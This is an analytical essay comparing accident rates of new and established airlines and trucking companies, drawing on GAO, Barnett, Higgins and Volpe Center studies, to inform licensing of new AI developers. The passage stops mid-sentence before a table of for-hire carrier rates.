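# Safety records of new entrants in hazardous regulated industries, and what they imply for licensing new AI developers

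## The question and how a safety record is measured

Governments license industries in which one firm's failure can badly hurt people outside it. An airline, a nuclear plant operator or a bank cannot legally operate without a licence, and the regulator that grants the licence can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. The regulator can judge an established firm by its past accidents, inspections and fines, but an applicant that has never operated has no such record. The regulator must still decide, and often the best evidence available is the record of earlier new entrants. Regulators of airlines, trucking companies, nuclear operators and banks have long had to decide how far to judge an applicant by those earlier firms, and the same problem has recently arisen for companies that build advanced AI.

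A new entrant is a firm in its first years of operating in an industry. Incumbents, the firms already established there, serve as the comparison group. There is no natural cutoff between the two, so researchers choose their own. In *Aviation Safety* (1996), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, counted an airline as new during its first five years of scheduled domestic service. An airline that started in 1986 was therefore new in the data for 1990 and established from 1991 onward. Earlier researchers had mostly counted an airline as new if it began interstate flights after 1978, the year the United States deregulated its airlines, so they still classed Southwest Airlines as new after nearly two decades of interstate flying.

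### Two expectations about newcomers

Many people expect newcomers to be more dangerous because their staff are still learning to work together, they often grow fast, and they may have little money in reserve for maintenance. Officials of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, suggested to GAO that a young airline's fleet may grow faster than the company can train people and maintain its aircraft. GAO was also concerned about shaky finances and the contracting out of major functions such as maintenance, which can cause an airline to lose control over the work.

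There is also reason to expect the opposite, because a newcomer must pass entry checks to get a licence and the regulator then watches it closely. A would-be US airline needs two authorisations from the Department of Transportation. For "economic" authority, officials assess the airline's finances, the competence of its managers and its disposition to obey the rules. For "safety" authority, the FAA examines its manuals, aircraft, facilities and personnel in several phases. According to GAO's *Certification of New Airlines* (1996), about half of applicants never completed the process, mainly because they lacked the money, so it seems to have screened applicants more for their finances than for their flying. From 1990 through 1994, FAA field offices inspected new airlines with large aircraft about three times as often, relative to their departures, as large established airlines, although no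 national guideline called for it. New commuter airlines, which fly smaller aircraft, did not get this extra attention.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to. Entry checks might remove the worst applicants and still leave a group riskier than the incumbents. Close monitoring might also give weak newcomers an ordinary accident rate, and a regulator who relaxed the monitoring because of that rate would remove what produced it. The FAA raised a version of this problem in its *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review from the later 1990s of what safety data can show. If inspectors step up surveillance whenever an airline runs into financial trouble, and the surveillance works, the data won't show a link between financial trouble and accidents even where one exists.

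A regulator can also be strict with newcomers without thinking they are worse. The same FAA review called new carriers "relatively unknown quantities" because even when one has met every certification requirement, the FAA knows less about its management and operations than about an older carrier's. On that view, extra scrutiny makes up for the regulator's lack of knowledge and should ease as the regulator learns more.

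AI has revived the argument over licensing new companies. A frontier AI developer trains general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, at or near the highest current capability. Supporters of licensing want a new company to need a licence before it trains or releases such a model, because a careless newcomer could do serious harm before it had any record for a regulator to judge. Opponents reply that a licence would shelter existing companies from competition, and that regulators do not yet know what to check for. How strict a licence for a new AI developer should be depends partly on whether newcomers are more dangerous, and older licensed industries have much longer failure records on which to compare them.

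### What to count, and what to divide by

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could happen. Calculating it requires choosing what counts as an accident and how to measure exposure.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, defines an aviation accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. This definition covers both a crash that kills everyone on board and an event in which one person breaks a bone. One of the fatal accidents in GAO's data involved an airline employee who walked into a turning propeller. Compilers of accident statistics also differ in what they exclude. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), an annual count for the worldwide jet fleet, lists 36 accidents for 2025. It excludes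 the crash of Air India Flight 171 because the international group that classifies accidents still had it classified as "unknown or undetermined" when Boeing published.

Incidents are events that affected or could have affected safety but did not meet the definition of an accident, such as an engine malfunction or a collapsed landing gear. GAO found 201 accidents and 2,879 incidents on scheduled US airlines from 1990 through 1994. The larger number makes incidents attractive as a measure, but they have two weaknesses. First, airlines report many incidents themselves, so a carrier that reports diligently can look worse than a careless one, and publishing the figures gives airlines a reason to report less. Second, it is unclear how well incidents predict disasters. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared major US airlines between 1990 and early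 1996 and found that those with more incidents per flight had, if anything, a slightly lower passenger death risk (a correlation of −0.10). For serious non-fatal accidents the correlation was −0.34. The FAA, which printed his results in its review, cautioned against taking them literally, which seems right given how few airlines he compared. The results still give little support for treating incidents as small-scale crashes.

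The choice of exposure measure can reverse a comparison, or create a difference where none exists. Suppose two airlines each fly 200,000 hours in a year. The first runs 200,000 one-hour flights and has four accidents, while the second runs 50,000 four-hour flights and has one. The first airline has 2 accidents per 100,000 hours and the second has 0.5, but both have 2 per 100,000 departures. If the first airline were the newcomer, a regulator who divided by hours would rate it as less safe only because its flights are shorter.

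Departures are the better denominator here because most of the danger is at the start and end of a flight. Boeing estimates that landing takes up 1% of a 1.5-hour flight, yet 35% of the fatal accidents from 2016 through 2025 happened during landing. Cruise takes up 57% of the time and had 10% of the fatal accidents. Adding Boeing's figures for take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing gives roughly 6% of the flight and 70% of the fatal accidents. The accident percentages are based on only 31 accidents, so one more or one fewer would change any of them by about three points. GAO divided by departures for this reason, on the advice of the FAA and the Safety Board.

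In *Is It Safe?*, a set of lecture slides, Barnett prefers to measure the probability that a person who picks a flight at random will die on it. His measure ignores the length of the flight, which has almost nothing to do with the risk of dying, and weights each crash by the share of passengers killed. A crash that kills one of a hundred passengers therefore counts for a hundredth of a crash that kills them all. Other industries need other denominators. Miles suit trucking because a truck can crash anywhere along its route, and researchers can use bank-years for banks, where one bank-year is one bank operating for one year.

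### How little a few accidents can prove

Rates can be misleading when the counts are small. One airline in GAO's data had a single incident in 150 departures, or 666.7 incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 5.4 for established airlines. That rate is not a credible forecast, because without that one incident it would have been zero.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the number of events observed. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, an airline that averages four accidents over a certain amount of flying will sometimes have two and sometimes seven. Calculating the interval means reasoning backward from the count to the average. If an airline had four accidents, the lower limit is the average at which four or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 1.1. The upper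 limit is the average at which four or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 10.2. Intervals calculated this way contain the true average at least 95% of the time, so they are called 95% confidence intervals.

| Accidents observed | Underlying averages compatible with that count (95%) | Top of the range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | about 220 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.4 |
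| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Of the two invented airlines, the one with four accidents in 200,000 departures could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.1 per 100,000. The one with a single accident in 50,000 departures could have a true rate from 0.05 to 11. Their observed rates are identical, but one could still be many times safer than the other.

The FAA made a similar point with dice. Its review compared one airline having four of six major crashes to one number coming up at least four times in six rolls of a die, and put the chance of that with a fair die at around 10%. The correct figure is about 5%, so the evidence against the airline is somewhat stronger than the FAA estimated, but far from conclusive. Real rankings also change much as they would by chance. When the FAA ranked eight major US carriers by passenger death risk over three overlapping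 decades, a different airline came first each time, and the best airline in one decade was in the bottom half in the other two.

Even a complete count of a newcomer's past accidents is only a small sample for estimating its future risk, which is what a regulator deciding on a licence needs to know. The Department of Transportation and the FAA told GAO that its numbers for new airlines were too small to compare fairly with those for established ones. GAO answered that it had included every event, so its rates were the actual rates for the period. That is correct as a description of 1990 through 1994, but GAO acknowledged that rates based on few departures may not predict longer-term performance.

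### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Most newcomers will come before a regulator with no accidents at all, and here a simple rule helps. Let each departure carry the same small chance *p* of an accident. The chance of *n* departures in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

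For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. The whole 5% goes on the upper side because zero events leave only an upper limit to estimate. Surgeons face the same problem as regulators, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to those reporting a series of operations without a death. It describes the rule as good for *n* above 30.

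In GAO's tables, new airlines with large aircraft made a combined 27,030 departures in their first year of operations and had no accidents. Dividing three by 27,030 gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 11 accidents per 100,000 departures. Large established airlines had 0.30 per 100,000 over the same period, so the new airlines' record was compatible with a rate about 37 times as high, or with a lower one. Lowering the limit to 0.30 would have taken a million departures without an accident, and all 29 new airlines together made only 295,637 in the five years GAO studied. While it was still new, none of them could have shown by its accident record that it was as safe as the established airlines.

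A clean record can be good evidence of safety if the exposure is large enough. Barnett reported that domestic jets in the richer countries made 70 million flights from 2000 through 2004 without an accidental passenger death (he counted the hijackings of September 2001 separately). The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about one fatal crash in 23 million flights. The death risk on such flights in the 1990s was one in 13 million, so the later record is good evidence of improvement.

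The upper limit is the worst rate that the record does not rule out. A regulator who, out of caution, used 11 per 100,000 as the expected rate for a new airline would be assuming something close to the worst case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on this situation, warns that such caution can backfire when the figure is used in later decisions. It recommends using all the available information, including what was known before the counting started.

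For a newcomer, most of that prior information is the record of other newcomers. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a whole group, and it serves as the starting estimate for a member with little record of its own. Groups accumulate exposure much faster than single firms do. Accordingly, the FAA's review found that researchers had detected real safety differences between groups of airlines but had failed to distinguish the individual airlines within a group. However, someone has to choose the group, and the review reported that experts disagreed over whether studies of new airlines had chosen well. For example, a company that began scheduled service after years as an on-demand air taxi might look like a newcomer, but GAO, at the FAA's suggestion, put such companies with the established airlines.

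## US airlines that entered after deregulation in 1978

Until 1978 the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly scheduled routes between US states and what they could charge. Two groups did nearly all of that flying. The trunk airlines descended from the 16 companies that held certificates when economic regulation began in 1938, and the local service airlines were added from 1944 onward to connect smaller towns. The Board let in almost no other airlines (Oster 2012, *Airline Safety After Deregulation*). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines open routes, drop them and eventually set their own fares. It also opened interstate service to companies that had flown only within one state (Southwest), to charter operators (World Airways) and to firms that had never flown (People Express). The number of large jet airlines grew from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985 (Savage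 1999, *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*). The FAA's safety rules still applied to all of them, but many people doubted that the new airlines would fly as safely as the old ones.

### Twelve times the death risk

The most alarming result came from an MIT master's thesis, *Airline Safety* (Higgins, 1987). Higgins counted a jet airline as a new entrant if it began scheduled service after October 1978, or if it was already flying and then grew at least fivefold. Air Florida, which had flown only within its own state, met the growth threshold. Southwest, Pacific Southwest and Air California did not, and she left them out of the comparison altogether. This left 17 new airlines, which made 1.67 million domestic flights from 1979 through 1986.

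Three of the 17 had a crash that killed passengers. An Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed on take-off in Washington in January 1982, killing 70 of its 74 passengers. Later that month, two of the 196 passengers on a World Airways DC-10 died in a landing accident. In September 1985, a Midwest Express DC-9 crashed on take-off and killed all 31. Higgins used Barnett's measure, which adds up the fraction of passengers killed in each crash. The total was 70/74 + 2/196 + 31/31, or the equivalent of 1.96 crashes that killed every passenger. Averaged over all the new airlines' flights, this gave a passenger who picked one at random a 1 in 855,000 chance of dying on it. On the established domestic airlines, the chance was 1 in 10.6 million over 1977–86.

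Higgins then calculated how often luck alone would produce a record this bad. At the established airlines' rate, 1.67 million flights should produce 0.158 full crashes on average. If crashes happen independently, the chance of two or more is

1 − *e*^(−0.158) × (1 + 0.158) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. Her test treats the established airlines' rate as exactly known, although it rests on the equivalent of fewer than four full crashes. One can allow for this by taking six full crashes, two on new airlines and four on established ones, and scattering them at random over all 41.5 million flights. The new airlines made 4% of those flights, and they would get two or more of the six crashes about 2% of the time. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely than Higgins's figure implies. Her result also survives the removal of one crash. With only one full crash against them, the new airlines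 would still have had six times the established airlines' risk. She had also left out a December 1985 crash by Arrow Air, one of the 17, because the flight was a military charter. Including it would have cut her 1% to about a tenth of 1%.

The published version, *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), covered 19 new jet airlines and reported that their death risk per flight in 1979–86 was about twelve times that of the trunklines, a statistically significant difference. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), which reviews the economic research on airline safety, gives the underlying risks as 1 in 870,000 for the newcomers and 1 in 11.8 million for the established airlines, a ratio closer to fourteen. The newcomers raised the national death risk, but they made so few flights that their effect was limited. The risk on all US domestic jets fell by about two-thirds, from 1 in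 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. For the established airlines alone, it fell by nearly four-fifths.

Rose points out that only 3 of the 19 newcomers had any passenger deaths, and each of the three had a single fatal accident. People Express made 523,000 flights without killing a passenger, New York Air made 232,000 and Midway 190,000, but these records are only limited evidence that most newcomers were safe and a few were not. If every newcomer had run the same risk of 1 crash in 855,000 flights, People Express would have expected only 0.6 of a crash, and would have had a better than even chance of having none. By the rule of three, its record was compatible with a crash rate around sixty times that of the established airlines. Higgins concluded that the data were too sparse to show whether the newcomers were alike in safety.

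### Fatal accidents and all accidents

Other researchers looked at the same years and found little or nothing wrong with the new airlines. Most of them had counted all accidents, including those that hurt nobody badly. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, used both kinds of count, which makes their paper the best place to see the difference. They compared the trunk and local service airlines with "other jet carriers", meaning every jet airline that deregulation had newly allowed into scheduled interstate service. Their rates for 1979–85, per million departures, were:

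| Worst injury to a passenger | New entrants | Trunk airlines | Local service airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Serious injury | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Minor injury or none | 1.51 | 1.30 | 1.53 |

The new entrants had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, four times the comparison rate of 0.22, but their rates on the other measures were about the same. The three fatal accidents are the same ones that Higgins counted, so the group made about 3.3 million departures. Three accidents in that many departures are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 0.19 to 2.6 per million, and 0.22 is just inside that range. Rose also reports Oster and Zorn's finding that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures among the new entrants, which amounts to two accidents, against 0.16 per million among the trunks.

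Oster and Zorn found nearly the same rate of passenger deaths on the new entrants (0.42 per million boardings) as on the trunks (0.38). The trunks had fewer fatal accidents for their size, but some of theirs involved much bigger aircraft. One American Airlines DC-10 crash in 1979 killed 259 passengers, more than twice as many as the new entrants' three crashes combined. Barnett's measure or a count of fatal accidents is better for judging whether an airline crashes too often, because neither depends on the size of the aircraft, but the number of deaths also matters.

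Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 new entrants with 20 established airlines over 1982–85, looking at maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, near midair collisions and total accidents. In a regression of total accident rates, new-entrant status had no significant explanatory power, even though all three of the newcomers' fatal accidents fell within these four years. There was weak evidence that the newcomers spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near collisions, though Rose cautions that they may have just reported fewer.

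Evans (1989) went further and concluded that new entrants were safer. He studied 105 airlines over 1971–87 with a model of each airline's accident rate that held other characteristics constant. The model has one coefficient for new entrants, about −1.3, and another for established airlines after 1978, about −0.50. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of the two accident rates is

*e*^(−1.3 − (−0.50)) = *e*^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45.

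Rose calculated from the unrounded coefficients that a new entrant had 44% of the accident rate of an otherwise similar established airline. She notes that this does not seem to be the calculation Evans reported. The result hardly changed when Evans restricted the new group to completely new companies. He suggested that regulators may have watched the newcomers more closely.

Evans's ratio compares new entrants with otherwise similar airlines, which helps to show whether newness itself is dangerous. A regulator estimating how many accidents the next batch of applicants will have needs the unadjusted rate. If newcomers tend to be small or short of money, and these traits cause accidents, a model that holds them constant leaves out part of the risk of admitting newcomers.

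The studies of total accidents are also limited because a small group of airlines will often show no significant difference even when one exists. If no accident appears in two rows of Oster and Zorn's table, the new entrants had about 3.3 accidents of all kinds per million departures and the trunks about 2.4. The new entrants' rate is nearly 40% higher, but it is based on about 11 accidents in 3.3 million departures, which are compatible with a rate anywhere from 1.6 to 5.9 per million. Rose reports that the difference in total accidents was not significant, but with so few accidents, that result would be expected even if the new entrants' true rate were 40% higher.

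Both sides may have been right, if the new airlines had an ordinary number of accidents but more of them were deadly. Rose's earlier work fits this explanation, since she had found that more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents but hardly fewer accidents in total. Among the new entrants, however, the evidence consists of only three crashes, one of which killed two people out of 196.

### Who counts as new

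Rose asked whether World Airways should be grouped with People Express, which had never flown before deregulation, or with Pacific Southwest, which had been flying within California since 1948. World was new to scheduled interstate service but had run charters for years. The grouping matters because World had two accidents in 1981–85, a rate of more than 51 per million departures, while the next highest rate among the 35 large airlines Rose studied was 12.5.

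Studies disagreed about which airlines were new entrants. Kanafani and Keeler classified Southwest as a new entrant and Pacific Southwest as an established airline, although each had started out flying within a single state. They also counted Braniff and Continental as new entrants because both had recently come back from bankruptcy, and gave each its own term in the model to keep it from distorting the result. Higgins treated Continental as an established airline throughout.

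In his 2012 slides, Oster split the new entrants of 1979–85 into two groups. Former intrastate and charter airlines had 0.50 fatal accidents per million departures, a little over twice the trunk airlines' rate of 0.22. Completely new airlines had 1.49, nearly seven times the trunk rate. This looks like evidence that earlier flying experience helps, even if it was of another kind.

The difference between the two groups depends on how Air Florida is classified. Only World's accident can account for the former intrastate and charter airlines' very low death rate of 0.01 per million boardings, so the other two fatal accidents, including Air Florida's, must be in the completely new group. But Air Florida had flown within Florida before 1978, and Higgins lists it among the intrastate airlines. Moving its 180,000 flights and one fatal accident to the former intrastate and charter group raises that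 group's fatal accident rate to about 0.92 per million flights and lowers the completely new airlines' rate to about 0.86, which leaves almost no difference between them.

The definition of a new entrant also explains part of the gap between Barnett and Higgins's twelvefold risk and the smaller differences found in other studies. Oster and Zorn's new entrants made twice as many flights as Barnett and Higgins's, largely because they included airlines such as Southwest that had no fatal accidents. Spreading the same 1.96 full crashes over 3.3 million departures gives a risk of about 1 in 1.7 million, six to seven times that of the established airlines. Rose regretted that nobody had analysed fatal accidents airline by airline, which would have shown how much the results depended on which airlines were included.

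### The first five years, 1990–94

GAO avoided some of this problem by using a five-year age cutoff to define new airlines, rather than grouping airlines by wave of entry. It found that new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures from 1990 through 1994, compared with 0.36 for established airlines. It also separated large airlines, whose aircraft had more than 30 seats, from commuter airlines, which mostly flew smaller ones.

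The most striking figure in GAO's report, the rate of 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures for large new airlines, represents 4 accidents. GAO gives 34 incidents for this group and a rate of 11.50 incidents per 100,000 departures, which implies about 296,000 departures and therefore 4 accidents. Both numbers match GAO's appendix. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated as in the previous section.

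| Airlines, 1990–94 | Departures | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, large | 295,637 | 4 | 1.35 | 0.37 to 3.5 |
| Established, large | 33,539,748 | 102 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| New, commuter | 1,866,002 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.92 |
| Established, commuter | 16,943,588 | 78 | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| All new | 2,161,639 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.32 to 1.03 |
| All established | 50,483,336 | 180 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

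At the large established airlines' accident rate, the large new airlines would have had 0.9 accidents on average, with about a 1.3% chance of four or more. So there was probably a real difference among large airlines, but its size is very uncertain, and the new airlines' true rate could have been anywhere from slightly above the established airlines' rate to more than ten times as high. Among commuter airlines there was no visible difference, with nine accidents where the established rate would have produced 8.6. The commuter comparison is more reliable because it includes more accidents.

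The overall accident rates, 0.60 for new airlines and 0.36 for established ones, overstate how much worse the new airlines were. Among established airlines, commuter airlines had more accidents per departure than large airlines, and commuter airlines made 86% of the new airlines' departures but only 34% of the established airlines' departures. At the established rate for each type of flying, the new airlines would have had about 9.5 accidents. They had 13, which is 37% more, while the overall rates imply 69% more. The 37% excess could easily be due to chance.

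The gap is again larger for fatal accidents than for accidents in general. The new airlines had 5 of the period's 45 fatal accidents but made only about 4% of the departures, so their fatal accident rate was nearly three times that of the established airlines. This comparison can't be adjusted for the mix of flying because GAO does not divide the five accidents between large and commuter airlines. Fatal accidents also include events other than crashes. In 12 of the 45, only one person died, and in 8 of those the person was not on the aircraft.

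GAO also broke the figures down by the airlines' years of operation:

| Year of operation | Large: departures | Large: accidents | Large: incidents per 100,000 | Commuter: incidents per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,030 | 0 | 3.70 | 5.59 |
| 2 | 112,435 | 1 | 12.45 | 8.44 |
| 3 | 115,325 | 0 | 7.80 | 11.63 |
| 4 | 14,826 | 2 | 33.72 | 6.09 |
| 5 | 26,021 | 1 | 19.22 | 4.82 |
| Established | 33,539,748 | 102 | 5.13 | 5.80 |

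In their first year, new large airlines had fewer incidents per departure than established airlines, and new commuter airlines had about the same number. The large airlines' rate more than tripled in the second year. The commuters' rate peaked in the third year at twice the established average, then fell below that average by the fifth. When GAO showed the FAA this pattern, officials said they had not been aware of it and guessed that the airlines' fleets had outgrown their organisations.

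The figures for large new airlines in their fourth and fifth years are based on too few events to support firm conclusions. The incident rate for each of those years comes from only five incidents. Three of the four accidents also happened in these two years, during only 41,000 departures, and only 3 of the 29 large new airlines had any accident, so one of them had two. In their first three years, the large new airlines had one accident in 255,000 departures, which is close to the rate for established airlines. The figures also do not follow one set of airlines through time. For each year of operation, GAO pooled the airlines that reached that year between 1990 and 1994, so the airlines in their second year were a different set from those in their fourth.

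Incidents were more numerous than accidents, so chance can be ruled out more firmly as the reason for the difference between new and established airlines. The new airlines together had 8.1 incidents per 100,000 departures, 52% above the established airlines' 5.4, and their rate was higher in both kinds of flying. But incidents were concentrated in some airlines, and 41 of the 79 new airlines had none. Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow here because they assume independent events, and a few troubled airlines can push up the group's rate.

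The FAA also opened far more enforcement cases against large new airlines, 64.3 per 100,000 departures compared with 7.8 for established ones. Part of this gap is detection bias, because inspectors visited the new airlines about three times as often per departure. But the FAA still opened about two and a half times as many cases per inspection against them, so the extra inspections don't explain the whole gap. Ten airlines accounted for 141 of the 190 cases. Commuter airlines are a useful check because the FAA inspected new and established ones about equally often, and their enforcement rates were close, at 7.0 and 6.2.

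The Department of Transportation and the FAA objected that the small numbers for new airlines produced "substantial negative bias" in the comparison. Small numbers make a rate unreliable in both directions, so "bias" is the wrong word. If anything, a small group of newcomers is more likely to look too safe when accidents are rare, because it will often have none. GAO replied that its purpose was to show the FAA where to direct its inspectors, so the objection did not affect its recommendations. That seems a fair answer for inspections, since an inspector who can visit only some airlines can decide to visit the newcomers without knowing whether their accident rate is 0.4 or 3.5. But a regulator who used the rate to set a number, such as a limit on flights, would need to know. GAO also said that its figures did not mean that new airlines were unsafe, and in a 1997 report it wrote that accidents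 are too rare for similar airlines to differ significantly in their accident rates.

GAO's data stop at the end of 1994, so they omit the decade's worst accident by a new airline, the ValuJet crash near Miami on 11 May 1996, which killed all 110 people on board. ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. Through 1994, its incident rate was 40% above the average for large new airlines, and the FAA inspected it about a third as often as the others. The crash led the FAA to recommend heightened surveillance of airlines in their first five years.

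### Later comparisons

Savage made a quick comparison of new and established jet airlines for 1991–95. That period overlaps heavily with GAO's, so the comparison is not an independent test. The 14 new airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against 5.05 for established ones, a statistically significant difference. The new airlines were also involved in more near collisions in the air (1.70 against 0.99), though Savage notes that this may depend on where an airline flies and that involvement does not imply blame. They had fewer recorded pilot deviations from the rules (1.48 against 2.46). Savage took the comparison as some evidence that recent entrants were less safe, and thought a more careful study would confirm it.

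By then the established group had changed. Savage's list of established airlines includes Southwest and America West, which had grown into major carriers. It also includes Midwest Express, whose 1985 crash accounted for about half of the newcomers' death risk in Higgins's data. Commuter airlines that flew larger aircraft, some with more than 30 seats, had the best record, with 2.38 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

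Savage then estimated how many extra deaths the new entrants caused. They made about 145,000 departures a year. Large airlines had 17.7 deaths per million departures in 1992–96, so established airlines would have had about 2.6 deaths a year on the same number of flights. Adding 50% for the new entrants' higher rate gives 1.3 extra deaths a year. The estimate assumes that deaths rise in step with accidents and incidents, which is doubtful because incidents tracked deaths poorly among the major airlines, but its order of magnitude is still informative. The new entrants flew so little that even a much higher risk added few deaths to the national total. This is how Barnett and Higgins could find a twelvefold risk while Oster judged in 2012 that the newcomers had had "no large effect" on safety. Oster added that the small numbers made their effect difficult to assess.

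Barnett repeated the comparison for 1987–96 and found a much smaller difference. The death risk was 1 in 3 million flights on new entrants and 1 in 7 million on the trunklines, and the difference was not statistically significant. He calculated that at the trunklines' rate, the new entrants had roughly a 40% chance of at least one major crash in the decade. That implies an expected half a crash over about 3.5 million flights. At a risk of 1 in 3 million, the same number of flights gives about one full crash, presumably ValuJet's. The new entrants therefore made around 350,000 flights a year, against about 59,000 for GAO's large new airlines. Barnett's group must have included many airlines well past their fifth year, so his result is weak evidence of how safe an airline is when it has just started.

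The newcomers' relative risk fell from twelve times to a little over two times from one decade to the next. Part of this drop may be real, since the surviving entrants gained experience and the weakest ones disappeared. Most of the 19 had gone out of business by 1991. But the drop is also roughly what one would see if the newcomers had always been a few times as risky and had been unlucky in the 1980s. Two full crashes in one decade and one in the next are too few to tell which explanation is right.

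Since then, mergers have largely erased the boundaries between the groups. Continental took over People Express and New York Air, American took over Air California and Reno Air, and Southwest took over Muse Air, Morris Air and AirTran, the name ValuJet had adopted after a merger. US Airways combined with Pacific Southwest and later with America West. In 2012 Oster named JetBlue and Virgin America as new entrants, but his comparison of new entrants with the old airlines still used accidents from 1979–85. American researchers seem not to have repeated the comparison in any detail for airlines founded after 2000. *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (Barnett, 2020) compared countries and decades worldwide, but not airlines by age, and found that the death risk per boarding in 2008–17 was less than half that of the decade before.

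As crashes become rarer, it gets harder to compare the safety of new and established airlines. Suppose established US jets now have one full crash in 23 million flights, the upper limit on risk that the rule of three gives for the fatality-free flights of 2000–2004. A group of new airlines that was equally safe and flew as much as GAO's large new airlines, about 59,000 departures a year, would average one full crash in roughly 390 years. At twelve times the risk, it would average one in about 32 years. A group flying ten times as much would average one every three years or so at twelve times the established risk, but at twice the established risk it could easily go a decade without one.

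## Trucking companies, nuclear operators and young workplaces

Trucks crash often enough that a comparison of new and established companies need not depend on three or four events, as the airline comparisons did. Starting a trucking company is also much easier than starting an airline. In the late 1990s a company could haul goods between US states once it had registered with the Department of Transportation and bought the required insurance, according to *New Entrant Safety Research* (1999), a summary by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which then regulated truck safety. *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), by the Volpe Center, the Department's transport research centre, reports that the number of registered carriers (companies that run trucks or buses) grew by about 90,700 between September 1997 and September 1999. At the end of that period almost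 18% of carriers had been registered for less than two years.

### The safety learning curve

Until 1980 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) tightly controlled which companies could carry other people's goods between states. The Motor Carrier Act of July 1980 made its permission much easier to get. Corsi and Fanara (1988), in *Deregulation, New Entrants, and the Safety Learning Curve*, asked whether the companies that entered afterwards were less safe. They used reviews that federal inspectors had made of for-hire carriers between September 1986 and April 1988, and they grouped the carriers by the date when the ICC first certified them. The Volpe Center reproduces the main results:

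| | Certified before July 1980 | July 1980 to December 1984 | 1985 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Had an effective system to control drivers' hours | 37.0% | 35.0% | 16.8% |
| Followed vehicle inspection procedures | 40.7% | 46.8% | 29.3% |
| Had a driver safety training programme | 33.7% | 32.0% | 17.4% |

The newest carriers, with about three years' experience or less, had 47% more crashes per mile than carriers that predated deregulation. Carriers with three to six years' experience had only 13% more, and they complied about as well as the oldest group. Corsi and Fanara called this pattern a safety learning curve, meaning that companies have fewer crashes as they gain experience in managing safety. They recommended that the ICC certify a new carrier only after it had shown it had a comprehensive risk management programme.

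The inspectors reviewed all three groups over the same 20 months, so the table compares companies of different ages and does not show whether any one company learned from experience. The same pattern would appear if the worst companies closed within a few years, or if the companies the ICC had admitted under its stricter rules were better from the start. Whatever the cause, the ICC had reason to expect more crashes from its next applicants.

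### The search for the same curve in the 1990s

The Volpe Center, with Corsi's help, tried to repeat the finding for all kinds of carriers, including private carriers, which move their own goods. Its 1995 study seemed to confirm the curve, with crashes per million miles falling from 0.505 for carriers in their first year to 0.411 for those more than ten years old. The Volpe Center later found two errors. It had counted only crashes classed as preventable, and the official definition of a crash had changed in March 1993, partway through the period its data covered. These errors rule out a comparison with the 1988 rates, but they do less harm to the study's comparison of young and old carriers because they applied to carriers of every age.

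For *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), the report behind FHWA's summary, the Volpe Center corrected both errors. It counted every crash that killed someone, sent an injured person for treatment away from the scene or left a vehicle needing a tow. It used only reviews from April 1993 through June 1997, which numbered 23,575. FHWA's summary gives the resulting rates:

| Age of carrier at review | Crashes per million miles |
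|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years | 0.758 |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.725 |
| 5 to 6 years | 0.818 |
| 6 to 8 years | 0.749 |
| Over 8 years | 0.673 |

The Volpe Center concluded that its data did not show a learning curve, because these rates rise and fall rather than falling at every step. It then divided the crashes that states had reported for 1996 by the number of trucks each carrier had registered. The oldest carriers, which had registered in 1987 or earlier, had 3.3 crashes per 100 trucks, slightly more than the 3.0 for carriers that had registered in 1995.

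In the study's first analysis, the oldest carriers had the lowest crash rate, and the youngest had 13% more crashes per mile. The Volpe Center wrote that new entrants seemed to have higher crash rates than the most experienced carriers, although it did not find the pattern strong enough to justify a safety programme by itself. It was testing for a smooth decline in crash rates with age, but a regulator only needs to know whether newcomers are worse. The trade news site Truckinginfo later overstated the result when it wrote that the study had failed to find a link between a carrier's age and its accident rate.

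On that question the studies from 1988 to 1998 disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Corsi and Fanara had looked only at for-hire carriers, and the Volpe Center calculated separate rates for for-hire carriers each time:

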